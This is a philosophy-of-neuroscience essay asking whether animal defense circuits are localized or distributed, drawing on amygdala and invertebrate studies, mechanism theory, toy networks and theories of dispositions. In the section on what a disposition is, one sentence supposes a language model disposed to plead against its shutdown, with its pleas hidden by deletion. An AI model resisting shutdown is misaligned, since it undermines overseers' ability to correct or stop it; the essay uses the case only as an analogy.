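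*Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* mentions a proposal that the response to carbon dioxide is more distributed, involving the locus coeruleus, the hypothalamus, the raphe nuclei of the midbrain and the amygdala. It also concludes that carbon dioxide can change people's feelings and bodily state without producing the defensive behavior that the amygdala coordinates. A panic attack is partly a reported feeling, and LeDoux distinguishes feelings from survival circuits, so the patients' panic is better evidence that fear can occur without an amygdala than that coordinated defensive behavior can.

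In mice, the amygdala does contribute to the fear response to carbon dioxide. The gas makes the brain more acidic, and some neurons in the amygdala carry a channel, ASIC-1a, that detects acid. *Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* describes how mice without the channel show less fear when they inhale carbon dioxide, and how restoring it in the amygdala alone brings their freezing back. Either people and mice differ, or the amygdala normally contributes in people too and other regions can produce panic without it. If the second explanation is correct, the patients demonstrate redundancy after all.

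### Reflexes that involve many neurons

The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced direct connections from sensory neurons in the siphon to motor neurons of the gill, and used changes in these connections to explain simple forms of learning. The reflex became a textbook example of behavior produced by a few identifiable cells.

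Zecevic, Wu and colleagues cast doubt on this picture in *Hundreds of neurons in the Aplysia abdominal ganglion are active during the gill-withdrawal reflex* (1989). They stained the ganglion, the cluster of roughly a thousand nerve cells that controls the gill, with a voltage-sensitive dye and recorded from many cells at once with an array of light detectors. A light touch to the siphon activated hundreds of neurons.

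Wu, Cohen and Falk (1994), in *Neuronal activity during different behaviors in Aplysia*, compared the gill-withdrawal reflex with respiratory pumping, a movement the slug makes spontaneously, and with small spontaneous contractions of the gill. The neurons active in each behavior overlapped heavily. Wu and colleagues proposed that the ganglion has one large network that produces different behaviors by changing its pattern of activity, rather than a small dedicated circuit for each.

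Neurons that are active during gill withdrawal do not necessarily help produce it. Suppose a touch activates 300 neurons, of which 30 move the gill. Some of the other 270 might register that the gill has moved, or receive signals that change nothing. Others might control the heart, as some neurons in the same ganglion do. A change in heart rate would still be part of the defensive response as LeDoux defines it, so a localist could not dismiss those neurons as irrelevant. Later experimenters disagreed about how much of the gill's movement the direct connections account for. To settle how many neurons matter, someone would have to silence them in different combinations and measure the withdrawal each time.

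The leech provides better evidence because researchers examined what individual cells do. When something presses on a leech's skin, muscles near that spot contract and those on the opposite side relax, so the body bends away. Each body segment has four pressure-sensitive neurons, one for each quarter of its circumference. Interneurons lie between these neurons and the motor neurons, and a dedicated design would have separate interneurons for each direction of bending.

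Lockery and Kristan (1990), in *Distributed processing of sensory information in the leech*, recorded from the interneurons one at a time and identified nine types that contribute to the bend away from a touch on the back. Most of these received substantial input from three or four of the pressure-sensitive neurons, so a touch on the belly also activated them. That activity favors the wrong movement, and other neurons have to outweigh it. The direction of the bend therefore depends on the combined output of the group, and no single interneuron represents one direction.

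Lockery, Wittenberg and colleagues had already asked in *Function of identified interneurons in the leech elucidated using neural networks trained by back-propagation* (1989) whether such an arrangement could work. They trained an artificial network to turn the leech's sensory inputs into the motor responses they had recorded. The units in the middle of the network developed mixed responses like those of the real interneurons, without being designed to. Training can therefore produce a distributed solution without any special pressure toward one, though evolution or development may have reached the leech's solution differently.

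A localist can correctly reply that nine types of interneuron, in a ganglion of about 400 cells, are still a limited set of parts. In the leech, the set is localizable, but the cells within it are not dedicated to particular directions. In the rodent evidence, localizability and dedication usually go together. This reflex and gill withdrawal are also only fragments of a defense circuit. They show that neurons can jointly produce a protective movement, but leave open whether a whole defense circuit could work that way.

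### Barrett and Finlay's argument from flexible action

Barrett and Finlay argue that control of defensive behavior is generally distributed. They describe their proposals as "friendly amendments" to the idea of survival circuits, but question whether a specific, preprogrammed circuit ever encodes a defensive behavior.

The argument begins with animals in the wild. Fleeing uses energy and interrupts feeding or mating, so an animal has to weigh these losses against the danger. Its choice depends on the kind of predator, the size of the animal's own group, the temperature, whether it is pregnant or carries parasites, and how much grass is on the ground. These conditions affect both which action the animal chooses and how it carries it out.

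Laboratories remove most of this variation. A rat in a bare box has no companions to warn it, nowhere to hide, and no obvious way to respond to a shock as it would to a predator. Barrett and Finlay think that such experiments make defensive behavior look more rigid than it is, and that researchers then match the rigid behavior to a circuit. Much of the evidence for the tone pathway is open to this criticism.

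They then turn to how the brain controls movement in general, using the example of an animal running from one point to another. The animal can take several paths, each path allows different combinations of hip, knee and ankle movements, and different muscle fibers can produce each joint movement. The brain has to assemble a suitable combination each time, because the ground may be soft or steep and the muscles may be tired. Neurons from the cortex to the spinal cord take part. Biologists call the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function *degeneracy*. Degeneracy is a form of redundancy when each element can do the job alone, and it lets a system tolerate damage and adapt to new conditions.

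Barrett and Finlay conclude that if defensive actions work like other purposeful actions, each one can arise from many different neural assemblies rather than from one dedicated circuit. Those assemblies would extend beyond the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray to include the cortex and the cerebellum.

This argument shows convincingly that no fixed set of neurons specifies every muscle contraction in an escape, but it covers only part of the circuit. Defenders of the tone pathway or the odor pathway can accept it, because their claim is that particular cells detect the threat and set off the defense. That trigger can be compact even if the motor system then carries out the defense in many different ways. Kunwar's experiment fits this division well, since the mice that ran when the light came on still had to coordinate their own legs.

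Barrett and Finlay could answer that detection is not separate from action either. They describe the brain as constantly predicting what the body will need and what each movement will feel like, combining signals about the goal, the surroundings and the state of the body from the start. On that account, a sight or sound is more an occasion for a response than its trigger. But their evidence that actions are assembled from many parts is mostly about the control of movement, and it extends to defense only if the two are alike. They also concede that the most basic reflexes, such as startle, may not depend entirely on goals formed elsewhere in the brain. Their zebrafish example includes a pair of cells that can start an escape with a single impulse.

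### Pessoa's overlapping networks

In *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* (2017), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa reaches a similar conclusion from the brain's connections. He argues that emotion depends on large networks that extend from the cortex to the brainstem. He writes about emotion in general rather than survival circuits, but his networks include the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray, and he applies the argument to action as well as feeling.

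Part of the case is anatomical. One study of the macaque cortex found a core of 17 regions with 92 percent of all possible connections between them. The basolateral amygdala also connects widely with the cortex, and the parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that its signals reach have several routes back to the cortex. With so many loops, it is hard to say where a circuit for defense would begin or end.

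Pessoa also relies on *functional connectivity*, which measures how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together. Regions can have strong functional connectivity without a direct anatomical link. Some adults have no corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain, yet their resting brain scans show patterns of coordination similar to other people's. If that coordination matters for what the brain does, very different wiring can support the same organization.

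Pessoa proposes overlapping networks in place of separate circuits. Each region has a membership value between 0 and 1 for every network. When Pessoa's group analyzed brain scans, they found that regions took part in several networks at once, and that regions belonging to more networks at rest tended to be active in a wider variety of tasks. The values also change over time, so a region might contribute mainly to defense at one moment and mainly to feeding at another. No region would then be dedicated to defense, and the defense network would be a temporary grouping of regions.

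LeDoux's objection that scans are too coarse applies fully here, because a region with intermediate values in two networks could contain a separate population of cells for each. Such an analysis would not detect the D2 cells that Mills and colleagues found. Functional connectivity also has the same limitation as the recordings from *Aplysia*. Two regions can be active together because one drives the other, because a third drives both, or because one receives a copy of a signal that it does not use.

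Pessoa cites one causal finding. When researchers chemically silenced the amygdala in macaques, coordination weakened among other regions, including several in the frontal and temporal cortex. This counts against a simple reading of the damage experiments behind the localized view. If a monkey loses a defensive response after such an intervention, the cause may be the loss of the amygdala's own contribution or the resulting disturbance in other regions. The finding also shows that parts of a network can differ greatly in influence, which a list of each region's networks does not capture.

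A more recent study, *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions*, shows how the two descriptions can fit together. It measured brain activity as people switched between hunting prey and escaping from a predator. Switching involved the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray, as in other animals, but also a wider set of regions, including some that people use to switch between purely intellectual tasks. Within that network, only the hypothalamus had activity associated with how well people coordinated their survival behavior, and this depended on its synchronization with the amygdala. The evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that the hypothalamus controls the switch. But it is what we would expect if a broad network produced the behavior and a small part of it had a special role.

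## What it means for a mechanism to be localizable

Researchers can agree on every experimental result about an animal's defenses and still disagree about whether its defense circuit is localized, because they use different criteria for localization. The leech's nine types of interneuron qualify as a localized mechanism if the criterion is a short list of cells, but not if each cell must serve a single function.

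### Mechanisms, decomposition and localization

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) give one of the most commonly cited definitions of a mechanism. They define it as a set of entities and activities whose organization regularly produces a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. The entities are parts such as cells or molecules, and the activities are what those parts do. For example, when one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that cross a small gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its electrical charge. If nobody knows which activity leads from one stage to the next, the explanation is incomplete.

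The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) finds four features in all the main definitions: a phenomenon to be explained, parts, causal relations between the parts, and organization. A part belongs to a mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, so the phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundary. Some later definitions drop the requirement that a mechanism work regularly, to allow for mechanisms that work only once or fail often.

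None of these definitions limits the number of parts or requires them to be close together. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, add that a mechanism need not coincide with any well-defined object. Their examples include the erosion of a riverbank and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue. They also allow a mechanism to branch, contain redundant routes and use the same part at several stages. A defense circuit could therefore be a mechanism even if it extended across the whole brain.

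In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson study decomposition and localization as two strategies that biologists use to explain complex systems. Bechtel (1997) explains in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that decomposition means identifying the smaller tasks that a system must perform to do what it does. Localization is the further step of finding the components that perform them. In a defense circuit, the tasks might include detecting a threat, weighing it against hunger and choosing a response. A researcher could work out that an animal must perform all three without finding separate cells for any of them.

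Bechtel describes a path that research often follows. Scientists first assign a whole ability to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he linked articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. They then divide the ability into tasks and assign these to different areas, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874. Finally, they discover feedback between the areas and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. Research on learned threats has taken a similar course, from a "fear center" to a four-stage pathway and then to a pathway with branches and backward signals.

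### Five requirements that can come apart

People who call a mechanism localized may have any of five requirements in mind:

- The mechanism has few parts.
- Its parts are dedicated to one function.
- Its parts interact strongly with each other but only weakly with the rest of the system.
- The behavior fails without those parts.
- The same parts produce the behavior on every occasion.

The tone pathway in rats, as usually described, seems to meet all five, at least roughly, so it is easy to treat them as a single requirement. Other systems meet only some of them.

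A mechanism can have dedicated parts even when it has many of them. A person has trillions of red blood cells throughout the body, and they do little except carry gases between the lungs and the tissues. The leech's interneurons, by contrast, are few but not dedicated to a single function.

Specialized parts can also interact strongly with the parts around them. Bechtel cites a map of the macaque's visual system with 32 areas and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Recordings still suggest that different areas process color, shape and movement.

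Localization is also separate from necessity. Craver and colleagues point out that either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of a person's blood. The kidneys are few and specialized, but removing one makes little difference. Conversely, a rat cannot freeze at a tone without a working heart, but that doesn't mean the heart detects the tone.

Finally, the compact set of parts that produces a behavior may differ from one occasion to the next. Rats, for example, can store a fear of a place in the basolateral amygdala, or elsewhere if that region is not working during training.

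### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) made the requirement of weak interaction precise. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts fall into groups whose interactions with each other are weak but not negligible. Each group then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" over a longer one.

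Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ considerably. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change, because each room affects the others only through its average temperature. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

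Simon also described this structure as a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry gives the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is small or zero. Researchers could make a similar table for a brain, with entries showing how strongly one cell influences another. If a defense circuit formed one of the blocks, they could predict its immediate response to a predator without knowing what the rest of the brain was doing. They could account for slower influences with a few summary quantities, such as how hungry the animal was.

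Simon had an evolutionary reason to expect such systems in nature. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches from about 1,000 parts and are interrupted, on average, once for every 100 parts they add. An interruption makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. The watchmaker who builds each watch in one go finishes about 44 times in a million attempts. The other first builds stable units of about ten parts and completes nine out of ten of these. Simon concluded that complex organisms would evolve far faster from stable intermediate forms than without them.

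He also suggested that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our understanding, because we could not keep track of so many interactions. This is a reason for caution about the rodent evidence, since researchers would find and explain compact, separable circuits first even if such circuits were rare in the brain.

In a later chapter, *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel doubts that brain regions are nearly decomposable. The visual system has as many connections running backward through its supposed stages as forward, and even more running sideways. Bechtel also thinks evolution seldom joins independent parts as the watchmaker does. It more often duplicates an existing part, and the copies are connected from the start and then specialize. Even parts that began separately can lose their independence. Mitochondria, which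 supply cells with energy, probably descend from free-living bacteria but now depend on proteins that their host cells make.

Bechtel's alternative is a *small-world network*, in which neighboring parts have many connections to each other and a few long-range connections keep the route between any two parts short. Local clusters can specialize even though activity elsewhere continually changes what they do. Bechtel therefore gives up near-decomposability but keeps localization. In Pessoa's example, silencing the amygdala disturbed coordination among other regions. On Bechtel's view, this shows only that the amygdala interacts strongly with those regions, and it could still have its own function.

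### Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test he called *mutual manipulability*. By this test, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behavior if changing what the part does changes the behavior and changing the behavior changes what the part does. Critics objected that the second condition makes no sense as a causal claim, because the behavior of the whole consists of what its parts do and so cannot also cause what they do.

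Craver and colleagues answered by restating the test in terms of the events that begin and end the behavior. They use a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head, and ask whether a particular touch-sensitive neuron is part of the mechanism. It is, they argue, if three experiments succeed:

1. The experimenter silences the neuron and touches the worm's head, and the worm fails to back away normally.
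2. The experimenter stimulates the neuron without touching the head, and the worm backs away.
3. The experimenter touches the head and records from the neuron, which becomes active as the worm backs away.

The activity must also match in kind and strength across experiments. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but its death is not evidence of its role in the normal response, because a light touch would never kill it. If the results match, the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat. According to Craver and colleagues, this is what it means for a part to belong to a mechanism.

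Kunwar's experiments on SF1 neurons in mice correspond to the first two steps. They satisfy the matching condition only if the light used to stimulate the cells produced activity similar to what a real predator produces.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a part that fails it may still belong to the mechanism. For example, removing one kidney has little effect because the other compensates. Craver and colleagues also mention a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed fitting in which the pedal axle turns. The bicycle will not go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, because it does not move. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that even the revised test does not resolve the confusion in Craver's original idea. Neuroscientists rely on all three kinds of experiment, whichever side is right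 about how parts relate to wholes.

### Three networks that freeze

Suppose three small artificial networks each control a simulated animal. In each network, a readout adds the activations of certain units, and the animal freezes if the total reaches 0.5. All these units are at zero when there is no threat.

- In network A, a single unit has an activation of 1 under threat.
- In network B, ten units each have an activation of 0.1 under threat.
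- In network C, a main unit has an activation of 1 under threat. A backup unit stays at zero, but takes over with an activation of 1 if the experimenter removes the main unit.

All three have a readout of 1 under threat, so they behave identically until someone removes a unit. The table lists the readout under threat after each removal.

| Units removed | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
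| None | 1 (freezes) | 1 (freezes) | 1 (freezes) |
| One | 0 (does not freeze) | 0.9 (freezes) | 1 (freezes) |
| Two | – | 0.8 (freezes) | 0 (does not freeze) |
| Five | – | 0.5 (freezes) | – |
| Six | – | 0.4 (does not freeze) | – |

An experimenter who removed one unit at a time and watched the animal would find the mechanism only in network A. B and C would look the same, although B's mechanism is spread over ten units and C's depends on two. Measuring the readout would distinguish them, because it falls slightly in B and not at all in C.

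The mechanism in network C could be harder to find than the one in B. Removing any six of B's units stops the freezing, so there are 210 different groups an experimenter could remove. In C, only one pair has that effect. If that pair were hidden among 10,000 units, the experimenter would have almost 50 million pairs to choose from. A failure to find important units therefore does not show that a mechanism is distributed, because it may be compact and redundant.

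The single unit in A passes all three of Craver's experiments, but no single unit in B does. Silencing one of B's units does not stop the freezing, and setting one to its natural value of 0.1 does not cause it. Raising one unit to 0.5 would make the animal freeze, but a threat never produces that value, so this would violate the matching condition. Any six of B's units pass as a group, because silencing them stops the freezing and setting each to 0.1 produces a readout of 0.6.

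It is still unclear whether each of B's units is really a part of the mechanism. Craver and colleagues mention an idea of the philosopher J. L. Mackie that may help with redundant mechanisms. On this approach, a component is a part if it belongs to some set that is enough to produce the outcome but would not be enough without it. Any five of B's units are enough for freezing, but four reach only 0.4, so each unit is necessary to any set of five that includes it. By this standard all ten units are parts, and a unit that contributed nothing would not be.

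The backup in C is harder to classify. It is inactive whenever the undamaged animal freezes, so it does not lie between the threat and the response in those cases. But it helps explain why the animal would still freeze after losing the main unit. We might say it belongs to the mechanism behind the animal's standing tendency to freeze, not to the mechanism of each episode. Craver and colleagues designed their account for particular events and leave extending it to general types for later work.

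### Units and directions

Suppose that network B's ten units also control feeding. When food is present, their activations alternate between 0.1 and −0.1. (Unlike the units described earlier, these can output negative numbers.) A second readout reverses the sign of the five units that food makes negative, then adds all ten. The animal eats when this total is at least 0.5, and food brings it to 1. Food alone does not make the animal freeze, because the positive and negative values cancel out in the freezing readout. A threat alone does not make it eat, because the feeding readout then adds five values of 0.1 and five of −0.1.

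If a threat and food are both present, the activations add up to an alternating pattern of 0.2 and 0. Both readouts are then 1. (A real defense circuit would also have to suppress feeding, which this example leaves out.)

No unit is now dedicated to defense. Removing any six units lowers the readouts for freezing under threat and for feeding when food is present to 0.4, so both behaviors fail. An experimenter who worked only with units would conclude that the network has no separate mechanism for freezing.

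The experimenter could instead work with a *direction*, a weighted combination of many units' activations treated as one quantity. The freezing readout gives every unit a weight of 1, so its direction is (1, 1, …, 1). To remove this direction, the experimenter calculates the average activation of the ten units and subtracts it from each of them:

- Under threat, every unit is at 0.1 and so is the average. All ten units fall to zero, and the animal does not freeze.
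- When food is present, the average is zero. Nothing changes, and the animal eats.
- When both are present, the average is again 0.1. Subtracting it turns the pattern of 0.2 and 0 into one of 0.1 and −0.1, which is exactly the pattern for food alone.

In this network, removing one direction abolishes freezing but leaves feeding intact, which no removal of units can do. The mechanism for freezing is spread over ten units but confined to a single direction, so whether it is localizable depends on whether we count units or directions as parts.

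Philosophers do not agree on what makes a mechanism localizable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stuart Glennan suggested in 1996 that it should be possible, in principle, to remove a part from its mechanism and study it in another context. A direction does not easily meet this standard, because it is a pattern across units and cannot exist without them. However, the standard may be too strong, according to the same entry, since some parts of biological mechanisms become unstable outside them. A direction does pass Craver's test, because removing it stops the freezing, setting the average to 0.1 causes freezing without a threat, and a real threat raises the average to 0.1.

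A direction that controls freezing is easy to find, so the loss of freezing when it is removed proves little here. The animal freezes when a weighted sum reaches a threshold, and the weights in that sum always define a direction whose removal will stop the freezing, however tangled the rest of the network is. The survival of feeding is more informative, because it depends on how the network represents the two conditions. If seven units were positive and three negative when food was present, food alone would raise the freezing readout to 0.4, and removing the freezing direction would lower the feeding readout from 1 to 0.84. With greater overlap, no experimenter could remove one function cleanly and leave the other.

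### Whether a distributed mechanism is still a mechanism

Network B is distributed, but it still fits Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism. Its units are entities, they pass on numbers, and the readout combines the numbers so that a threat regularly leads to freezing.

In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in neuroscience violate both. These explanations rely on the pattern of connections in a whole network and on how its activity develops over time. Philosophers must then either stretch the concept of a mechanism to include such cases or accept that they are not mechanistic. If Silberstein and Chemero are right, a sufficiently distributed defense system could have a good scientific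 explanation without having a mechanism.

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that this argument defeats only one kind of decomposition, which he calls *atomism*. In atomism, researchers specify each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, then explain the whole from those functions. He agrees that complex brains do not work like this, but argues that a part's function can change with context and that researchers can still say what the part contributes in each one. For example, the units in B contribute to freezing when there is a threat and to feeding when there is food. C's backup does nothing until the network is damaged, and then it produces the whole response.

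Burnston also quotes the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, who holds that assigning several functions to one structure violates the specialization that a mechanism requires. By that standard, B would stop being a mechanism for freezing as soon as its units also served feeding. This is hard to accept, because a threat would still produce freezing through exactly the same steps. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson widens the concept of a mechanism. Using a type of retinal cell as his example, he argues that Craver's framework is too narrow to cover every good mechanistic explanation in neuroscience.

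Burnston's reply works easily for B because each unit adds 0.1 whatever the others are doing. It would help less if each unit's effect depended on the activity of thousands of others. There could then be so many contexts that listing the parts' functions explained nothing, and only a description of the whole network might be useful. This would limit what researchers could understand, as Simon warned, but organized parts would still produce the behavior.

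The choice between a localizable mechanism and a distributed disposition therefore combines two questions. One is whether the parts that produce the behavior are local or distributed. The other is whether having a survival circuit depends on those parts at all, or only on what the system reliably does. A, B and C share a disposition to freeze under threat while they are undamaged, and each has a mechanism that produces it. Machamer and colleagues observe that people know aspirin can relieve headaches because they know that it does. Similarly, an observer could know that an animal is disposed to freeze without knowing which of the three networks controls it.

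## Whether a reliable disposition is enough

If a survival circuit is just a disposition, networks A, B and C all have the same kind of circuit, and so does anything else that responds to threats in the same way. Whether this is plausible depends partly on what a disposition is. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is a state of a thing or only a fact about how the thing would behave, and about whether dispositions can cause anything.

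### What a disposition is

To call a vase fragile is to say, roughly, that it would break if dropped. It is fragile even if it sits on a shelf for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers since Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s have held that ascribing a disposition to something always implies a conditional of this kind. Max Kistler's *The Material Mind* likewise says that a sea slug that has learned to react to a new stimulus has acquired a disposition, because it would now react if it met that stimulus.

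Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a brittle glass is one that is liable to shatter when something hits it, not one in some hidden state called brittleness. Calling the glass brittle helps us predict and explain what it does, but the blow causes the break. Ryle applied this to character as well. When a polite man passes the salt, he does so because he heard his neighbor ask for it, and calling him polite describes what kind of man he is. Ryle also noted that many dispositions have no single typical result. A gregarious animal does many things that a solitary one does not, and a defensive disposition would be varied in the same way.

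A vase can be fragile even when the conditional "it would break if dropped" is false. If the floor is mounted on springs, the vase may survive the fall, but the springs do not make it any less fragile. Similarly, a live wire is disposed to give a shock, but if a device cuts the power whenever someone touches the wire, the wire loses that disposition at the moment of the test. A disposition can therefore be present without ever producing the expected response, and a good record of responses is only evidence for it. If a company deleted every plea against shutdown that its language model produced, users would never see one, but the model would still be disposed to plead.

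A thing can also break reliably without being fragile. A steel cup held over a buried mine would break if dropped, but only because of the mine. *The Material Mind* uses a similar example to show that a disposition belongs to the object itself, not to its surroundings.

David Armstrong thought that Ryle had left out the state that underlies a disposition. On his 1968 position, as summarized in *Dispositions, states and causes*, a thing has a disposition if it is in a state that causes the relevant behavior, or would cause it if the occasion arose. It must be possible, at least in principle, to describe that state without mentioning the disposition. For a brittle glass, the state is the way its molecules are bonded, and philosophers call it the *basis* of the disposition. Armstrong identified the disposition with its basis, so the brittleness of a particular glass is its molecular structure.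 He later compared this with genetics, where biologists defined genes by what they do in heredity and then discovered that they are sections of DNA. Godfrey-Smith (2020) explains in *Materialism, Then and Now* that Armstrong treated the mind in the same way. We identify mental states by what they cause, especially in behavior, and science can then discover which brain states have those effects.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, agreed with Armstrong that every disposition has a causal basis. But they argued that the disposition is distinct from its basis and causes nothing. *The Material Mind* gives two reasons for thinking them distinct. One disposition can have several bases, as when glass and eggshell are both fragile but differ in structure. A thing's disposition could also have had a different basis. On this view, to be fragile is to have some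 property or other that makes a thing break when dropped. That property causes the breaking, and the fact that the thing has such a property is not a further cause.

### The argument from function

An argument for the dispositional reading runs as follows:

1. What makes something a survival circuit is its function.
2. Systems with very different layouts can perform the same function.
3. So the concept of a survival circuit does not require any particular layout.

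The first premise fits LeDoux's practice of classifying circuits by the problem they solve. But LeDoux also traces survival circuits back to mechanisms in early forms of life, and wants to let "conserved circuits do the heavy lifting" in place of the familiar names of emotions. This suggests that common descent may be part of what he means. Biologists classify traits both by function and by descent. The wings of a bat and a fly have the same function but evolved separately, while a bat's wing and a human arm have different functions but evolved from the same limb. If survival circuits are classified by descent, an artificial network could protect itself perfectly and still not have one.

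This objection does not help the localized reading, because it would exclude any artificial network, even one with a compact, dedicated pathway, for not descending from an animal. It is also hard to reconcile with LeDoux's willingness to extend survival circuits to insects and worms because they may share principles of organization with mammals. Descent is better understood as explaining why mammals' circuits are so alike. Even if it were part of the definition, we could still ask whether an artificial network has the functional equivalent of a survival circuit, and whether that equivalent must be localized.

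The second premise is an instance of *multiple realization*, in which different physical arrangements do the same job. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work differently. The difference might be like that between a program that reasons directly in English and one that first translates English into logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent, and the same seems true of an animal that avoided predators by unfamiliar means.

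But multiple realization does not establish the dispositional reading. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately and are built differently, yet both are compact organs devoted to seeing. Defense circuits might likewise vary across species and still be localized in each one. Some functions also limit which layouts can perform them. A fish that has to start turning within a few hundredths of a second cannot pass the signal through a long series of neurons.

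A system could in principle perform the function of a defense circuit without a dedicated pathway, since Network B froze under threat using ten units that also controlled feeding. Leeches similarly bend away from a touch using cells that do not each serve one direction. Nobody has yet shown that an animal's whole defense circuit works like this. This is therefore a good reason not to make a dedicated pathway part of the concept, but it does not show that any real defense circuit lacks one.

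The inside of the system may still matter. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's book, Daniel Dennett points out that a person can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how banks maintain them, but he adds that the mind is not so straightforward. Even in a bank, an investigator would have something to find. However the bank's computers store the balance, a deposit has to change what the customer can withdraw, the interest the account earns and the figure on the next statement. If the bank produced each of these separately, with nothing connecting them, it would not be keeping a balance.

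### Whether a disposition can cause anything

By definition, a survival circuit controls an animal's responses. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, a disposition does not control them. The basis of the disposition makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate, so the term "survival circuit" should refer to the basis.

Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. Saying that rats freeze at threats because they are disposed to freeze at threats seems just as empty. *The Material Mind* accepts that the general statement is empty but argues that a claim about a particular case may not be. If a smoker fell asleep because of the opium, she did not fall asleep merely because she was tired. Similarly, if a rat froze because of its defensive disposition, it did not stop moving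 because it was cold or drugged. The claim is informative because it rules out other causes, but it doesn't explain how the rat freezes.

Armstrong would answer the causal objection by saying that the disposition is identical to its basis, and so causes whatever the basis causes. He called the difference between them a "verbal distinction that cuts no ontological ice". We can describe the same state by what it does or by what it is made of.

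This reply can allow one disposition to have many bases, even though fragility cannot be identical to both the structure of glass and the structure of eggshell. Block and Fodor separate two identity claims. One identifies types with types, so fragility in general would have to be a single physical structure. The other identifies particular instances, or *tokens*, and requires only that the fragility of this glass is the structure of this glass. Armstrong's position, as *Dispositions, states and causes* presents it, concerns a particular disposition in a particular object, so it can allow a different basis in another object. He can also accept that a thing's disposition might have had another basis, just as a town's mayor is the person who signed an order even though the town might have elected someone else.

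Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could reply that fragility is distinct from its basis, as the office of mayor is distinct from the person who holds it, and that only the basis causes the breaking. The dispute about survival circuits does not depend on who is right. If Armstrong is right, a survival circuit can be both a disposition and a cause, and if his critics are right, the circuit is the basis of the disposition. Either way, something inside the system has to cause the responses, but it does not have to be small. The basis of B's disposition to freeze is a pattern across ten units, and in another network the basis might be a pattern across ten million.

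*The Material Mind* rejects an assumption it finds on both sides, that only the microscopic properties of a thing's parts can cause anything. It argues that a disposition can belong to the whole system, differ from the properties of the parts that explain it, and still cause behavior. For example, a desire belongs to the person, not to some of the person's neurons. If this is right, the overall organization of a network could cause its defensive behavior even if no smaller set of units did. Others, including Jaegwon Kim, hold that the real causes are always at the lower level. A survival circuit can be distributed even if they are right, because many small causes can produce behavior together.

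Ryle would have refused to look for a basis. Armstrong complained that Ryle never identified what in the world makes statements about dispositions true. Thomasson replies that this misses Ryle's main point, because he did not think such statements were meant to describe an inner state. Ryle's view may be right about how people talk about minds, but it does not fit survival circuits, because scientists who say a rat has a defense circuit mean to describe something in the rat that controls what it does.

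### A lookup table for defense

A more radical version of the dispositional reading would ignore a system's internals and credit it with a defense circuit if it gave the right output for every input that could reach it. It would be unfair to attribute this view to Ryle, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* says it is a fundamental misapprehension, though a widespread one, to read him as tying the mind closely to behavioral responses.

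The bare version has trouble with paralysis. A rat under a paralyzing drug does not freeze, flee or do anything else when it meets a cat, but it still has its defense circuit. Block discusses a similar problem for definitions of intelligence and shows how to repair them by using *capacities*. A capacity is what a system would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having working muscles. With this repair, the bare version gives the right answer about the rat, but it now has to refer to conditions inside the system.

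Block's main example shows why the concession has to go further. He imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on. It answers sensibly whatever the person types. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

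He extends the idea to a robot. If its sensors register only limited detail, the robot can receive only a finite number of signal sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each in a table. For a robot rat built this way, the table would give the movements a real rat would make after every possible history of sights, sounds and smells.

Does the robot detect a threat to itself? When a cat appears, the robot finds the right entry and runs away. The programmers recognized the danger when they wrote the entries, but nothing in the table marks the entries with cats as having anything in common. The entry for a cat glimpsed from the left is no more closely linked to the entry for a cat glimpsed from the right than to any other.

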